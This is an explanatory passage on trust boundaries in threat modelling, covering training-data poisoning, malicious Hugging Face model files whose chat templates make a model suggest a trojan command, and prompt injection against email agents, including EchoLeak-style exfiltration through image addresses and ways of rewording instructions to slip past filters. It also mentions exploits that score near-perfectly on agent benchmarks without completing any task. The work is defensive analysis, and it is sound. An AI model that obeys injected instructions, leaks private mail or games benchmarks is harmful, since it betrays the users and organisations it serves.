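Strict rules also make larger systems less useful. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that includes attacks. With the information-flow checks on, all attacks of one type failed, but SPA's baseline score for useful work fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. This was mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in sensitive actions. Many legitimate jobs require such plans, such as paying the amount on a supplier's invoice. A practical agent therefore needs some endorsements, and its security depends on how good they are.

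### Related ideas

A system's **attack surface** is the set of places where an attacker can try to get in, and it can change without moving a trust boundary. If the farmer accepts orders through a web form and as uploaded spreadsheets, then turns the uploads off, the attack surface shrinks but the boundary between him and his customers stays where it was. UC Davis's draft guidelines for developers, however, treat the two terms as synonyms, and Microsoft's *Security Briefs* similarly describes file readers and network services as the trust boundaries. Leviathan Security defines a component's trust boundary as all the attack surfaces against it, so under that definition turning off the uploads would shrink the boundary too.

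An **entry point** is a place where data or requests come in. Security Innovation's *Create a Threat Model Step 3* (2011) recommends concentrating on the entry points at trust boundaries, since data arriving there will probably need more validation. Not every entry point is at a trust boundary. If the farmer's stock program sends figures to his order program, the order program has an entry point for them, but no trust boundary separates the two programs because he controls both and trusts them equally.

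The **network perimeter** is the edge between an organisation's network and the internet, usually guarded by a firewall. Security Innovation expects it to be the first trust boundary, and gives the border between a web server and a database server as another example. Both servers can be behind the same firewall, so a team that equates trust boundaries with the network perimeter would miss the boundary between them, which an attacker who takes over the web server will reach next.

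The **trusted computing base** is the set of parts whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes a language model's weights in this set, along with the software that runs the agent's tools. It also puts a trust boundary between the model's output and that software, because an attacker's text may have influenced the output. A part can therefore belong to the trusted computing base even though other parts must not trust its output, since "trusted" here means that the owners depend on the part, whether or not it is trustworthy.

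### Four hard cases

**An authenticated partner sends bad data.** A restaurant logs in to the farmer's website with the right password and orders eggs it doesn't intend to pay for. The flow crosses a trust boundary because the restaurant controls one end and the farmer controls the other. The login shows which account placed the order, which may justify a higher trust level than a stranger's, but it doesn't show that the restaurant will pay. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) makes the same distinction between proving where something came from and proving that it is safe to act on.

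An honest partner's mistakes need a different analysis from an attack. A commenter on Regehr's post notes that probability can help against errors but not against an adversary, who makes the unlikely event happen every time. If the restaurant mistypes one order in 10,000 and the mistake costs £5, the farmer can ignore it, but a thief with the restaurant's password can send the same bad order repeatedly.

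A definition based only on privilege puts no trust boundary between two programs that have equal privileges but different authors. Microsoft's 2007 post *Threat Modeling, once again* allows for one, since a component may distrust another that runs at the same level. Leviathan Security draws the boundary according to whether the system isolates the programs from each other. Phone apps have separate identities, so each can be a threat to another. Programs on a Windows desktop all run under one identity with no protection from one another, so Leviathan treats them as a single party.

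The definition by control and trust also puts a line between the desktop programs, if "controlling party" includes whoever writes a program and its updates, not just the person who runs it. No mechanism enforces this line, which is a good reason to draw it, because the team can then decide whether to install the second program at all. Some people reserve the term **security boundary** for a line that a mechanism fully enforces. Leviathan attributes this usage to Mark Russinovich of Microsoft.

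When a supplier sends a signed file, a valid digital signature shows that the file matches what the holder of a particular key signed. Nobody can tamper with the file in transit unnoticed, so it keeps the supplier's trust level. The signature can't raise the file above that level. In the SolarWinds attack, customers accepted updates with valid SolarWinds signatures, but the signatures did not show that the company had built the updates from its intended source code. Kim and colleagues conclude that checking the finished program against its source before signing would have interrupted the attack.

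They found the same pattern in 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025, in which data passed a working check that did not establish what the recipient needed to know. They excluded six other incidents because the check was missing or broken. The 75 cases come from public reports of real attacks rather than a random sample, so they are good evidence that the mistake recurs on many kinds of system but can't show how common it is. The definition of a trust boundary therefore has to require an endorsement that matches the intended use. Knowing that data is unaltered since signing is enough to detect tampering in transit, but not to justify running a program.

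Suppose a shop pays an employee to mark customers' reviews as genuine or fake, and trains a filter on her labels. Her labels cross a trust boundary, even though she works for the shop and has permission to write them, because she is an external entity on the programmers' diagram, like any employee at a keyboard. *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (2024) describes an exercise in which students name the untrusted party at each boundary, and one suggested answer is an employee with valid credentials.

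The shop might reasonably give her the same trust level as the filter's training data when she writes labels, and a lower one if she tries to change the training program. A team that needs this distinction can assign a separate level for each purpose.

Even if the employee is honest, her labels depend on reviews that strangers wrote. A seller can write a fake review carefully enough that the employee marks it as genuine. The propagation rule gives the label the seller's level unless the employee's judgement is good enough to count as an endorsement. Asking a second employee to label the same review would catch many careless errors, but a review written to fool one employee may well fool both.

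## Trust boundaries in training data, model files and prediction services

The bank's card-fraud classifier, like the shop's review filter, learns from labels that depend on outsiders. We can find its trust boundaries by assigning trust level 1 to every part the bank runs and level 0 to every merchant, cardholder and data vendor. Four of the eight flows then cross a boundary. A1 and A2 connect the bank to merchants, A4 brings in cardholders' reports, and A5 brings in the vendor's data. The other four flows stay inside the bank.

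The propagation rule, by which an output is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input, marks all eight.

| Flow | Crosses a boundary? | Where the outsider influence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A1, payment details | Yes | The merchant supplies them |
| A2, decision | Yes | The service computes it from the payment and the model |
| A3, payment and decision | No | A1 and the model |
| A4, fraud reports | Yes | Cardholders write them |
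| A5, device reputations | Yes | The vendor supplies them |
| A6, past payments with labels | No | A3, A4 and A5 |
| A7, new model file | No | The training job computes it from A6 |
| A8, model file in use | No | It is the same file |

The rule gives the new model file a trust level of min(1, 0, 0, 0) = 0, because the training job has level 1 but the payments, the labels and the bought data all have level 0. The bank's own model therefore has the same trust level as a stranger's payment, even though no outsider can open or edit it.

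### Training as a lasting input

This odd result is correct, because stored data continues to affect decisions through the models trained on it. Suppose the bank retrains its model on the first of every month, using the previous twelve months of payments. A payment on 15 March affects one decision when it arrives through A1. It then helps to train twelve successive models, from April's to the following March's, so it has some influence on every decision for a year. One payment's influence is probably tiny, but a merchant can submit thousands of payments.

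A fraudulent payment can corrupt the training data even if the bank declines it. Nobody loses money, so the cardholder may never complain, and the bank treats payments without complaints as honest. The next model then learns to accept similar payments. A merchant could exploit this by submitting fraudulent payments that he expects the bank to decline, then trying again after the bank retrains the model. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, warn more generally about loops in which a model's output returns as its input. The bank would do better to pay analysts to label a sample of declined payments than to leave them all out of the training data, which would leave the next model with few examples of the fraud that the current one catches.

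Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* examines Husky AI, an image classifier that accepts pictures from users. It lists the threat of an attacker uploading large numbers of wrongly labelled images, but marks it as not applicable because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads. At the bank, A3 and A6 provide the route into training that Husky AI lacks.

### Microsoft's advice to assume compromise

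The advice to rethink trust boundaries for training data goes back to Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews. They tell reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because teams relied on unvetted public data and had no standard way to detect tampering.

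Their review questions include these, slightly reworded:

- If somebody poisoned your data, how would you know?
- Are you training on inputs that users supply?
- Could you trace a bad entry back to the point where it entered the dataset?
- Can you quarantine the bad data and return to an earlier model?
- Can your data provider report a compromise to its customers?

Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its models on oil futures data from a trusted website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the data. The company is still connected to the genuine site, so checking the site's identity doesn't reveal the tampering. The bank has the same exposure through A5, because someone could break into an honest vendor's systems and give a gang's phones excellent reputations.

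Mercor, a supplier of training data, suffered a breach in 2026. It hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, the breach was linked to an attack on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group posted samples of what it claimed was stolen data, and Meta reportedly paused all its work with Mercor. The case supports the assumption that providers get compromised, but it is not evidence of poisoning, because Mint does not report that anybody altered training data.

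In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack is puzzled by the idea that teams should change how they view trust boundaries. He takes it to mean that they should consider where their training data comes from and mark the boundaries there, which he sees as just keeping track of all their trust boundaries. He argues that the question about user-supplied inputs amounts to asking whether the team drew a diagram that includes its training data. His own sketches on the blog show three systems with identical left-hand sides and different sources of training data on the right, so that readers can see what each choice changes.

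Shostack is right about A1, A4 and A5, which any careful diagram of the bank would show as flows that cross a trust boundary. But a diagram that marks only ownership gives the bank no reason to worry about A6 or A7. It also doesn't show how far to trust the vendor. The bank could draw A5 correctly and still give a reputable vendor level 1, a mistake that Microsoft's assumption prevents.

He also objects that review questions suggest an inspection just before launch. He would write them in the future tense ("how will you know?") and add a question about what the team will do each time it adds a new data source. Before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the bank could then require the vendor to agree to report breaches.

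Microsoft has since turned to other systems. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* concentrates on language models and agents. It advises teams to first map where untrusted data enters, and to treat every boundary where outside data can influence "prompts, memory, or actions" as high-risk by default. It mentions data poisoning only in a table comparing AI with traditional systems. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to document data flows and trust boundaries during design, much as Shostack wanted. It still lists the 2019 guidance, but as a resource for generative AI applications. The bank's reviewers would probably get more from the original questions than from either newer page.

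### What checks on training data can endorse

If the bank assumes that everything is compromised, all eight flows are marked as carrying outsider influence, and the mark doesn't help the bank choose between them. The mark can help only if some checks are good enough to count as endorsement, and the usual checks on training data are only partial.

**Data checks** look for suspicious entries before training. McGraw and colleagues recommend searching for outliers, mismatched units and strange distributions, and Marshall and colleagues suggest measuring the data every day and raising an alert when it shifts. These checks would probably catch a vendor file in which every phone suddenly had a perfect reputation, but not a merchant who makes fraudulent charges so small that cardholders overlook them, because those payments look ordinary. McGraw and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows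 how a filter works can design data to pass it.

They advise engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker can control. The answer depends on which data the bank counts. If the bank trains on 10 million payments a year and the dishonest merchant submits 2,000, he controls 0.02% of the data. But he controls all the data about his own shop, which may be enough for his attack if the model takes the shop into account.

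**Provenance records** show where each entry came from and when. Suppose the vendor admits that an attacker had access to its systems from 3 to 10 March. With good records, the bank can remove the data from those dates and retrain, using February's model in the meantime. Without them, it might have to discard everything it bought from the vendor. Provenance makes recovery easier but doesn't raise the data's trust level, since an accurate record can point to a dishonest or breached source.

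**Holdout tests** measure a new model on payments that the bank kept out of training. The bank can run one between A7 and A8 and reject a model that makes too many mistakes. This is a reason to retrain in batches, because learning continuously from each payment leaves no natural pause for a test.

A holdout test is good at catching broad damage but poor at catching a targeted attack. If 20 of 100,000 test payments come from the merchant's shop and the model gets all of them wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Even that drop may not appear, because the test labels come from the same cardholders. If they overlooked the small charges, a model that approves the fraud will be scored as correct.

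The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), where McGraw and colleagues did their analysis, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that a model can do well on security tasks without being secure. It cites research that found exploits earning near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task. The bank's private test would be harder for an outsider to exploit than a published benchmark, but its score also covers only what the bank thought to test.

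These checks allow the rule to distinguish between threats. The bank can use a holdout test to endorse a model file against general corruption, and distribution checks to endorse the vendor's data against crude tampering. No check so far addresses the missing complaints about small payments at one shop. The bank could look for these by telephoning cardholders about payments they haven't reported. A random sample of 10,000 of the year's 10 million payments would include only about two from the dishonest merchant, so the bank would do better to sample a few dozen from each shop that looks unusually profitable or has grown quickly.

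### Pretrained models and packages

The bank trains its model from scratch. If it instead started with a pretrained model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, the download would add a data flow across a trust boundary into the training job. The model's weights might contain a backdoor, or the files might contain ordinary malicious code, which an attacker could write without knowing anything about fraud detection.

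*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, attackers added a Windows trojan to the end of GGUF files, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. Programs that run the models don't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. The attackers later changed the chat template, the part of the file that determines how a program builds its prompts. They added an instruction for the model to begin each answer with a command that would unpack the trojan.

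*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report on the case, notes that users had to run the command to be infected, and that chatting with the model was not enough. There were therefore probably far fewer victims than downloads, despite Düzgün's title. Five repositories in 3.27 million is also a very low rate, although a scan can detect only the tricks it was designed to find.

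The attackers' timing matters more to the bank than these totals. A team that checked the chat template before the change would have found nothing wrong, so an endorsement should apply only to the exact version of the file that was checked. Düzgün also released a tool that can make a clean copy of a GGUF file with the same weights. This removes hidden programs, but would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

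Even a fraud classifier, which can't suggest a command to anyone because it doesn't write text, could be vulnerable to a file that runs code when a program loads it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports one such case, which the security company JFrog discovered in November. The settings file of a fake Llama model directed the loading program to the attacker's code. Anyone who loaded the model with an option that permits such code would have run a password stealer before the program read any weights. JFrog found no real victims.

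A model's popularity is weak evidence that it can be trusted. In May 2026 a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but also a suspicion that the attackers had inflated the count to make the model look trustworthy.

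The software packages that a training job installs also cross a trust boundary. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) explains how attackers reached LiteLLM, the software linked to the Mercor breach. They first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the bad version. The attackers' malicious versions of LiteLLM were then available for only 40 minutes. The figure of 2,500 organisations is one security company's estimate of exposure, and the company says the estimate needs independent verification.

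In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company had accidentally published a key in May, then removed the file without cancelling the key. The malicious package was online for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. A bank that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks. It would also have received security fixes a day late, which seems acceptable for a training job with no direct contact with the internet.

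### Sensors

Some systems take their input from a camera, microphone or other sensor. Even if a company owns the sensor, the scene in front of it belongs on the diagram as an external entity, because anyone who can stand there controls some of the data. Marshall and colleagues describe a coloured light that prevents a self-driving car from recognising a stop sign. Sophos' *Unravelling the Attack Surface of AI Systems* mentions researchers who used small pieces of tape to confuse image recognition models. Access control doesn't prevent these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need to log in to anything.

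The access an attack requires depends on where in the system the attacker intervenes. Microsoft's catalogue of failure modes lists adding noise to an X-ray image as an attack that needs no special privileges. Shostack disagreed after drawing a diagram of the system. He argues that once the image has reached the clinic's data store, an attacker needs permission to write the altered version back. An attacker who uses coloured light needs no such permission, because the change happens before the camera records anything.

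The card terminal in each shop acts as a sensor for the bank, reporting the place and the device. But the terminal sits on the merchant's counter, so owning it wouldn't let the bank control what the merchant does with it. McGraw and colleagues recommend overlapping sensors of different kinds, so the bank might compare the terminal's location with that of the cardholder's phone. The merchant would then have to fake both locations, although a thief who had stolen both the card and the phone would pass.

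### Prediction services

A prediction service has to answer queries from outsiders, and even permitted answers can reveal the model or its training data. Marshall and colleagues observe that many attacks begin with legitimate access. The dishonest merchant has an account and a contract, and every payment he submits is a query that the bank has agreed to answer. Requiring a password keeps strangers out but doesn't prevent him from using his own account to attack the model.

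Under the secrecy rule, a model trained on customers' records is as secret as those records, and so is any decision computed from it. If the bank applied the rule strictly, it could not answer merchants at all. It therefore has to declassify something, and how much depends on what it returns. "Approve" or "decline" reveals at most the answer to one yes-or-no question. A score with three decimal places has about 1,000 possible values, so it can reveal about as much as ten such answers, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over 5,000 payments, the merchant could learn at most the answers to 5,000 yes-or-no questions from decisions, but about 50,000 from scores.

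Marshall and colleagues suggest rounding the scores. Rounding to one decimal place would cut the limit by roughly two-thirds. McGraw and colleagues warn that a system without confidence scores is much harder for people to use correctly. A shopkeeper who sees only "decline" can't tell a borderline case, where she might ask for identification, from an obvious theft.

Limits on the number of queries work badly for a bank, because a busy supermarket may send more payments in a day than the number of queries a black-box evasion attack typically needs. A limit on unusual declined payments would inconvenience fewer honest shops.

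An account also doesn't show who is making each request. Marshall and colleagues warn that a partner with valid access can build its own service on top of a model and pass on other people's requests. If the bank gave a payment processor one account for 500 small shops, it couldn't tell which shop was probing the model unless the processor identified the shop.

### The Berryville component list

McGraw and colleagues discuss many of the same topics without starting from trust boundaries. They divide a generic machine learning system into nine components. Five mainly concern training: the raw data, the step that turns it into datasets, the datasets themselves, the learning algorithm and the evaluation of the result. The other four concern use: the inputs, the trained model, the program that applies it and the outputs.

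McGraw and colleagues then list the risks to each component, 78 in total, and suggest controls for many of them. A team maps its own system onto the nine components and works through the list.

They also classify attacks into six types, by whether the attacker manipulates or extracts something and whether the target is the data, the input or the model. They consider the learning algorithm a much smaller security risk than the data. They describe data sources as the part of the system furthest from its behaviour, but think these may be the easiest part to manipulate unnoticed.

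The list covers problems that trust boundaries don't reveal. One is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and handles new cases badly. McGraw and colleagues say that overfitted models are particularly easy to attack. But the list can't show which outsiders can reach which component. It includes data poisoning for both the bank and Husky AI, and only the diagrams show that users' inputs reach the training data in just one of the two systems. McGraw and colleagues intended the list as a baseline and say that each design deserves its own analysis.

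In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack complains that some of the 78 risks overlap, such as data confidentiality and insecure storage, and that the list mixes attacks with failures and their consequences. He notes that the analysis doesn't examine data flows. He thinks including them would have reduced the overlap but made the list more repetitive. He calls the result "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", and suggests that somebody could build its core into a tool.

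Dark Reading's *IriusRisk Brings Threat Modeling to Machine Learning* describes a library, based on the BIML framework, for use in threat modelling software. Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Machine Learning (ML) Security Card Game* is a deck of 68 cards based on the same framework. BIML published a separate list of 81 risks for large language models in January 2024. The library and the cards should make the framework's 78 risks easier to use, but finding out who benefits from them would require a trial with real teams, of the kind Shostack proposed in his review.

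## Trust boundaries in language model applications and agents

The bank's model receives an amount, a place and a device in separate fields, and nothing a merchant writes in one field changes the meaning of another. By contrast, the company's standing instructions, the employee's request, a supplier's message and last month's notes all reach the email assistant's model as one long piece of text, and the model may act on an instruction in any of them.

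### Instructions and data in one sequence

Software splits the prompt into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Developers can put labels around the supplier's message to mark it as data, and model makers can train a model to give the company's instructions priority. Both measures make the model less likely to follow the supplier's instructions, but neither guarantees that it won't, because the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence.

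Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably judge how important an instruction is from its source. A company can't just turn off instruction-following, because the assistant needs it to carry out the employee's request.

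A trust boundary is defined between two parts of a diagram, so the definition is hard to apply to a prompt. The mailbox and the standing instructions are separate parts and can have different trust levels, but once the program joins their contents into a single piece of text, there are no longer two parts to draw a boundary between.

### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose the farmer's website finds a customer's orders by pasting the name she types into a database command. She can type a quotation mark to end the name early, then add a condition that makes the command return everybody's orders.

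The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a blank where the name belongs and sends the name separately as a value. The database then compares whatever the customer typed with the names in its records and never treats it as part of the command. This fixes that query completely and doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection in the way that developers can mitigate SQL injection. His December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only ever predicts the next token, so developers have no built-in separation to enforce. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he doesn't claim to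 have proved it.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both involve mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C thinks the comparison has become dangerous because security staff with web experience assume that prompt injection has a similar fix. Willison also says that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

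David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker doesn't have. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that a language model can't be, so designers should limit what it can do when it goes wrong. He says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. For the email assistant, this means reading the whole mailbox and sending any of it to anyone.

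He has little confidence in filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison is similarly suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent 20 of them would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries.

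### The email assistant's nine flows

The company can still draw trust boundaries around the model. The main boundary surrounds the company. The employee is inside it at trust level 1, because the assistant works for her, and outside senders are at level 0. Since the concern here is people outside the company, the two flows between the employee and the program don't cross this boundary, but they would if programmers drew it around their own code.

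| Flow | Crosses by ownership? | Where the outsider influence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| B1, request | No | None, if the employee writes it herself |
| B2, incoming mail | Yes | Outside senders write it |
| B3, messages fetched from the mailbox | No | They are the same messages |
| B4, prompt | Yes | It contains the messages and the notes |
| B5, text and tool calls | Yes | The model computes them from the prompt |
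| B6, outgoing mail | Yes | The program builds it from the model's output |
| B7, notes to keep | No | They also come from the model's output |
| B8, notes from earlier sessions | No | They are the notes saved through B7 |
| B9, answer | No | It comes from the model's output |

Four of the nine flows (B2, B4, B5 and B6) cross a boundary when boundaries are defined by ownership. The propagation rule adds B3, B7, B8 and B9 because they carry outsider influence, which leaves out only B1.

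B4 and B5 cross a trust boundary because another firm runs the model. Even if the company trusted that firm completely and gave it level 1, the model's output would still have level min(1, 0) = 0, because the prompt contains a stranger's text.

B1 can easily lose its clean status. If the employee pastes a paragraph from the supplier's message into her request and asks what it means, B1 carries the supplier's text. The program can't detect this from the login, which shows only that the request came from her account.

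B9 is a different kind of risk because the recipient is a person. An employee is unlikely to obey a command addressed to a language model, but she may well believe a false answer. If a message causes the model to report that the supplier has changed its bank account, she may pay a thief without the assistant taking any action.

### The mailbox and the memory

A diagram that shows only ownership puts a company's mailbox inside the trust boundary, although strangers write much of what it contains. A threat model should therefore give a trust level to each message rather than to the whole mailbox. The program can record which messages came from outside when it fetches them, and this record should stay with a message when a colleague forwards it.

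The record has to exist before the program builds the prompt. Afterwards, nobody can reliably tell which phrase in the model's answer came from which message, so the program has to treat the whole answer as level 0.

The memory is easier to overlook because only the assistant writes to it. Suppose the assistant reads the supplier's messages on Monday and saves a note. On Tuesday the employee asks it to remind her team about a meeting. The assistant reads no mail for this task, but the program adds Monday's note to the prompt. Tuesday's prompt therefore has level 0, and so does the reminder.

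If the program loads every note into every session, one note from a session that read a stranger's mail lowers the trust level of all later sessions until somebody deletes the note. The company could store notes from sessions that read only trusted text separately from all other notes, and the program could leave out those other notes whenever the model has access to tools that matter.

Another option is to record the supplier's preference for mornings in a fixed format instead of free text. If the program lets the model choose only "morning", "afternoon" or "no preference", a malicious message can cause the wrong choice, but it can't leave an instruction in the note.

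### The model as asset, control and threat actor

In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (2024), David Brauchler of NCC Group, a company that tests the security of its clients' applications, argues that an AI model can occupy three positions in the same threat model.

The model is an asset because it may hold secrets from its training data or prompt, and because it uses expensive computing power. It can be a control if the system relies on it to keep something safe, such as when a company tells its assistant never to reveal salaries. Brauchler also treats the model as a potential threat actor, because anybody who can get text into the prompt may be able to direct its actions, even if the model has no bad intentions. He advises designers to plan as though the model might act as an attacker would.

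He gives the example of a model that halts a factory when conditions threaten somebody's life. The factory can keep the model but should add ordinary checks for conditions known to be dangerous, so that production still stops if the model misjudges them.

The rule that follows is to deny the model anything that a threat actor should not have. A stricter and simpler version, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. If several parties have supplied text, the model should have only the powers that all of them share:

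powers(model) = powers(party 1) ∩ … ∩ powers(party n).

An employee may read her mailbox and send mail to anyone, while a supplier may only send mail to her. Once the supplier's message is in the prompt, the model should not be able to search the rest of the mailbox or write to anyone else.

Limiting the assistant to the employee's own permissions would be a much weaker defence. It would stop her from using the assistant to read a colleague's mail, but she is allowed to read and forward her own mail, and those are the permissions the supplier wants to use.

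If applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the assistant from doing much of its job. For example, it couldn't compare the supplier's proposed delivery dates with the employee's calendar, because the supplier has no right to see her calendar. The company can accept this limit, make an exception or divide the work between separate calls to the model.

### Dividing the work

In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler describes several ways to divide a language model application. The simplest, the gatekeeper pattern, uses two model calls. The first handles the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The second processes the untrusted text and has no access to sensitive functions. Both calls can use the same model, because only the text and the tools need to differ.

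Suppose the employee asks the assistant to agree a delivery date with the supplier. The first call receives her request and outputs a query for the supplier's proposed dates. The program gives the supplier's message to the second call, which must return up to three dates. Ordinary code checks that each one is a real date in the next 60 days, then passes them to the first call, which compares them with the calendar and drafts a reply. The program takes the supplier's address from the company's records, not from the message.

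A malicious message can still cause the second call to return the wrong dates. But one date out of 60 carries less than 6 bits of information, since 2⁶ = 64, and three dates carry less than 18, which is far too little for a useful instruction. The check confirms only that the value is a date, so the employee should still look at the date before the lorry leaves.

Brauchler recommends numbers and choices from a fixed list for this purpose, and says ordinary code must check them. He warns against using one language model to validate another's output, because the attacker's text may influence both. He also warns that the second call's output stays untrusted. If the employee wants a summary of the message, the program can show her the summary directly and put a placeholder in the conversation that the first call sees. Without the placeholder, the attacker's text would reach the first call as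 soon as she asked a follow-up question.

Applications with many functions can use more elaborate designs. In an orchestration tree, a trusted call chooses which of several single-purpose calls should handle a task, but never reads what they produce. In a state machine, the program changes the available functions at each stage of the conversation, so that, for instance, the purchasing function is unavailable while the model is reading reviews.

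All these designs are weak at the point where the trusted call receives its input. If the employee pastes the supplier's text into her request, the gatekeeper pattern passes that text to the call with the tools, and the company is as exposed as it was without the pattern. Brauchler says that the patterns have worked in real deployments but gives no figures. He is still persuasive on the narrow claim that a model can't leak a mailbox it can't read, because that depends on the program's permissions and not on the model's behaviour.

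### Rules about dangerous combinations

Willison's **lethal trifecta** is a simpler rule about data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Any two of these without the third are acceptable under this rule.

The trifecta follows from the two propagation rules. If the mailbox has secrecy 1 and the supplier's message has trust level 0, a prompt that contains both produces an output with secrecy max(1, 0) = 1 and trust level min(1, 0) = 0. The output is secret, and a stranger may have influenced it. If the program can send it out through B6, the stranger may be able to choose what data leaves and where it goes.

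The outward channel is easy to miss. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as such a channel, including one that loads an image or provides a link for the user to click. If the window that shows the assistant's answers loads images automatically, an attacker can get the model to put stolen text in an image's address. B9 would then reach the outside, even though the diagram shows it ending at the employee. Removing the assistant's permission to send mail would not stop this.

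Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email agent much like the one here. That agent could accept mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment without private data, or send only mail that goes to trusted recipients or that somebody has checked. The last option is probably the only practical one for the company, because its staff need to read and answer suppliers' mail.

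The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state as well as sending data out. The table compares the rules on five designs, with the rule about shared powers taken literally.

| What the assistant can do | Shared powers only | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' mail and the whole mailbox, and send to anyone | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids without supervision |
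| Read strangers' mail and the whole mailbox, and delete messages | Forbids | Permits | Forbids without supervision |
| Read strangers' mail and the whole mailbox, and only display plain text to the employee | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Read strangers' mail but no private data, and post on the company's public page | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Read only files that the employee wrote, and send to anyone | Permits | Permits | Permits |

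The fourth design is the most contentious. A stranger could use it to publish a false announcement in the company's name without stealing anything. Soon after Meta published its rule, Willison objected in an addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although it can cause harm without any private data.

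His objection is right about the diagram, but how much it weakens the rule depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the company's public page counts, the design has all three properties and needs supervision. A team could therefore reach either answer by choosing its definition, which is a weakness in a rule meant to be simple. Meta says that following the rule isn't enough to protect against other threats, such as an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges, and that teams should still give each agent as few privileges as possible.

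Memory causes another problem because Meta applies its rule to a session and treats a fresh context window as a new start. If the program loads notes from a session in which the email assistant read a stranger's mail, the new context is not fresh, and the company has to count those notes as untrustworthy input. Saving a note also changes state, so a literal reading of the rule would require approval for B7 as well as B6.

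Human approval also has limits. Meta mentions that some users confirm a warning without reading it, and that asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective for some background tasks. An employee who approves forty routine messages a day may not notice when one has an extra recipient. The company could reduce the number of approval requests by automatically sending replies to known suppliers if ordinary code has built them from fixed parts.

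### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the exploit against Microsoft's Copilot, shows the trifecta in a commercial product. In the variant Sotiropoulos describes, asking Copilot to summarise an email thread results in private mail going to an outsider.

On the email assistant's diagram, the attack would cross trust boundaries in three steps. The outsider's text first enters the company's mailbox (B2), which is an ordinary event. It then joins private data in the prompt (B3 and B4). Finally, an output containing the private data leaves the company (B6). The first and last steps cross a line of ownership. The second would mix a stranger's text with private mail even if the company ran its own model, in which case B4 would not cross a line of ownership.

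Training staff to recognise suspicious links would not have helped, because the attack needs no click. Under the Rule of Two, an assistant with these powers would have needed approval before sending anything out, and an attentive employee might have questioned why a summary required an outgoing message.

In June 2025 Willison listed Microsoft 365 Copilot among several products in which researchers had found exploits of this type within a few weeks. He also listed fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT's Operator agent in February 2025. These cases are good evidence that large companies keep making the same design mistake. They don't show how often criminals exploit it, because researchers found these cases by looking for them.

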